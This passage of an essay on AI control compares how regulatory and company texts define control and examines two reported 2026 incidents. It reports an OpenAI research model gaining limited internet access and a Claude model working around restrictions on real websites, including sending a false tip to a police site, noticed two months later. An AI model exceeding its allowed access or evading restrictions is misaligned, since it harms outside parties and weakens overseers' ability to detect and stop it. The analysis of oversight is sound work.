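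OpenAI has also described a procedure for intervening. In August 2026 it announced that it had paused some training for two weeks while it strengthened its safeguards. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes new monitoring tools designed to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff can't confirm within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm, they have to pause the training run or evaluation at once. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, the company's largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error, remained on hold while it gathered more evidence of alignment.

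Under the procedure, staff stop an AI by default if they are unsure whether it is dangerous. The whole process should take at most an hour, but the hour starts only when the tools detect something.

Applying the four questions from the first section shows how much the main texts differ:

| Text | Systems | Outcome | Certainty | Duration | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | The most advanced general-purpose models | People can direct, modify and shut down the model | "Reliably", with no number | The model's life, with regular reviews | Tolerable risk |
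| SB 53 | Models above a computing threshold | No mass casualties or very large property losses | No limit on risk | Continuing, with yearly reviews | Published risk management |
| International report | General-purpose AI | Someone has control, or can regain it at bearable cost | Not specified | Not specified | Nothing, as it only describes a risk |
| Superintelligence statement | Superintelligence | Safety and control, both undefined | Broad scientific consensus | Not specified | Scientific agreement and public support |
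| Anthropic's constitution | Claude | People can oversee and correct the model | An aim of training | The current period of AI development | A working ability to intervene |
| OpenAI's pause procedure | OpenAI's training runs and evaluations | Staff can stop worrying activity | Depends on detection | While a run or evaluation lasts | A working ability to intervene |

None of these texts requires a mathematical proof, so most of the impossibility results don't directly apply to them. The containment theorem, for example, is about judging every program, while a company following the European code has to judge only its own models and may rely on evidence that leaves some uncertainty.

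An argument that control of superintelligence will probably fail would matter much more. Under the code, a company may not proceed with a model whose risks it finds unacceptable. If assessors became convinced that any superintelligence had, say, a 10% chance of permanently escaping control, signatories could hardly call that risk acceptable. The code would then in effect forbid them to build one, even without a proof that control is impossible.

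### Two events in 2026

Two incidents from the autumn of 2026 show how much a judgment about control depends on the definition of control. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that one of its research models had gained limited internet access in September. The company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, in most cases by working around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal and suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations.

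Neither company had control by Yampolskiy's standard, which requires 100% certainty and so allows no unintended actions. The same is true under a literal reading of the Hawley-Blumenthal bill if the models went beyond their intended scope.

Under the European definition, the companies partly lost control. They couldn't reliably direct their models, but they could still stop the work and change the conditions under which the models ran. Chin and colleagues' definition also gives a mixed result. OpenAI failed at one goal, presumably keeping the model off the internet, but could still pursue more important ones, such as preventing serious harm.

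People kept control by the international report's definition. OpenAI's 11-day pause must have been expensive, but recovery was clearly possible and the cost was hardly extreme. Neither event would be a reportable loss of control under SB 53 unless it caused death or injury. People also kept control by Carlsmith's definition, because no rogue AI came close to dominating the planet.

It is harder to judge whether Claude's actions were "broadly safe", because that depends on why a restriction existed. Under the constitution, Claude should not work around a restriction meant to let people oversee the model. But working around an ordinary obstacle in a task, such as a rule on someone else's website, could be wrong without undermining Anthropic's oversight.

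The events also show why a stop button isn't enough: someone has to notice a problem before they can order a stop. OpenAI reported in November that it could now halt a model's output within 35 seconds of such an order. But in one of Anthropic's cases, a Claude model sent a false tip to a police website, and *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites*, an October 2026 article in The Business Times, describes a two-month delay in detecting and reporting it. In Carey and Everitt's terms, the delay was a failure of vigilance. The case didn't test whether the model would obey a stop order, because nobody knew there was a reason to give one.

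In both events, certain safeguards failed, but that doesn't prove Yampolskiy's claim that every possible safeguard for a superintelligence must fail.

The companies' recovery doesn't refute the claim either. Yampolskiy accepts that people can control some AI in some situations, and these models were not superintelligences that kept rewriting themselves. Ellen and Landry's argument is about machines that maintain themselves without people for centuries, so a recovery within weeks or months barely tests it.

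The events bear more directly on the dispute between Yampolskiy and LeCun about whether people will get to learn from small failures. Here they did, and both companies changed their practices afterwards. LeCun would expect this, but it doesn't show that the first failures of a much more capable AI would be small too. To find out whether control is improving, researchers would need to know how often such incidents happen, how many go unnoticed, and how the rate is changing. They can't learn this from two incidents that the companies chose to publish.
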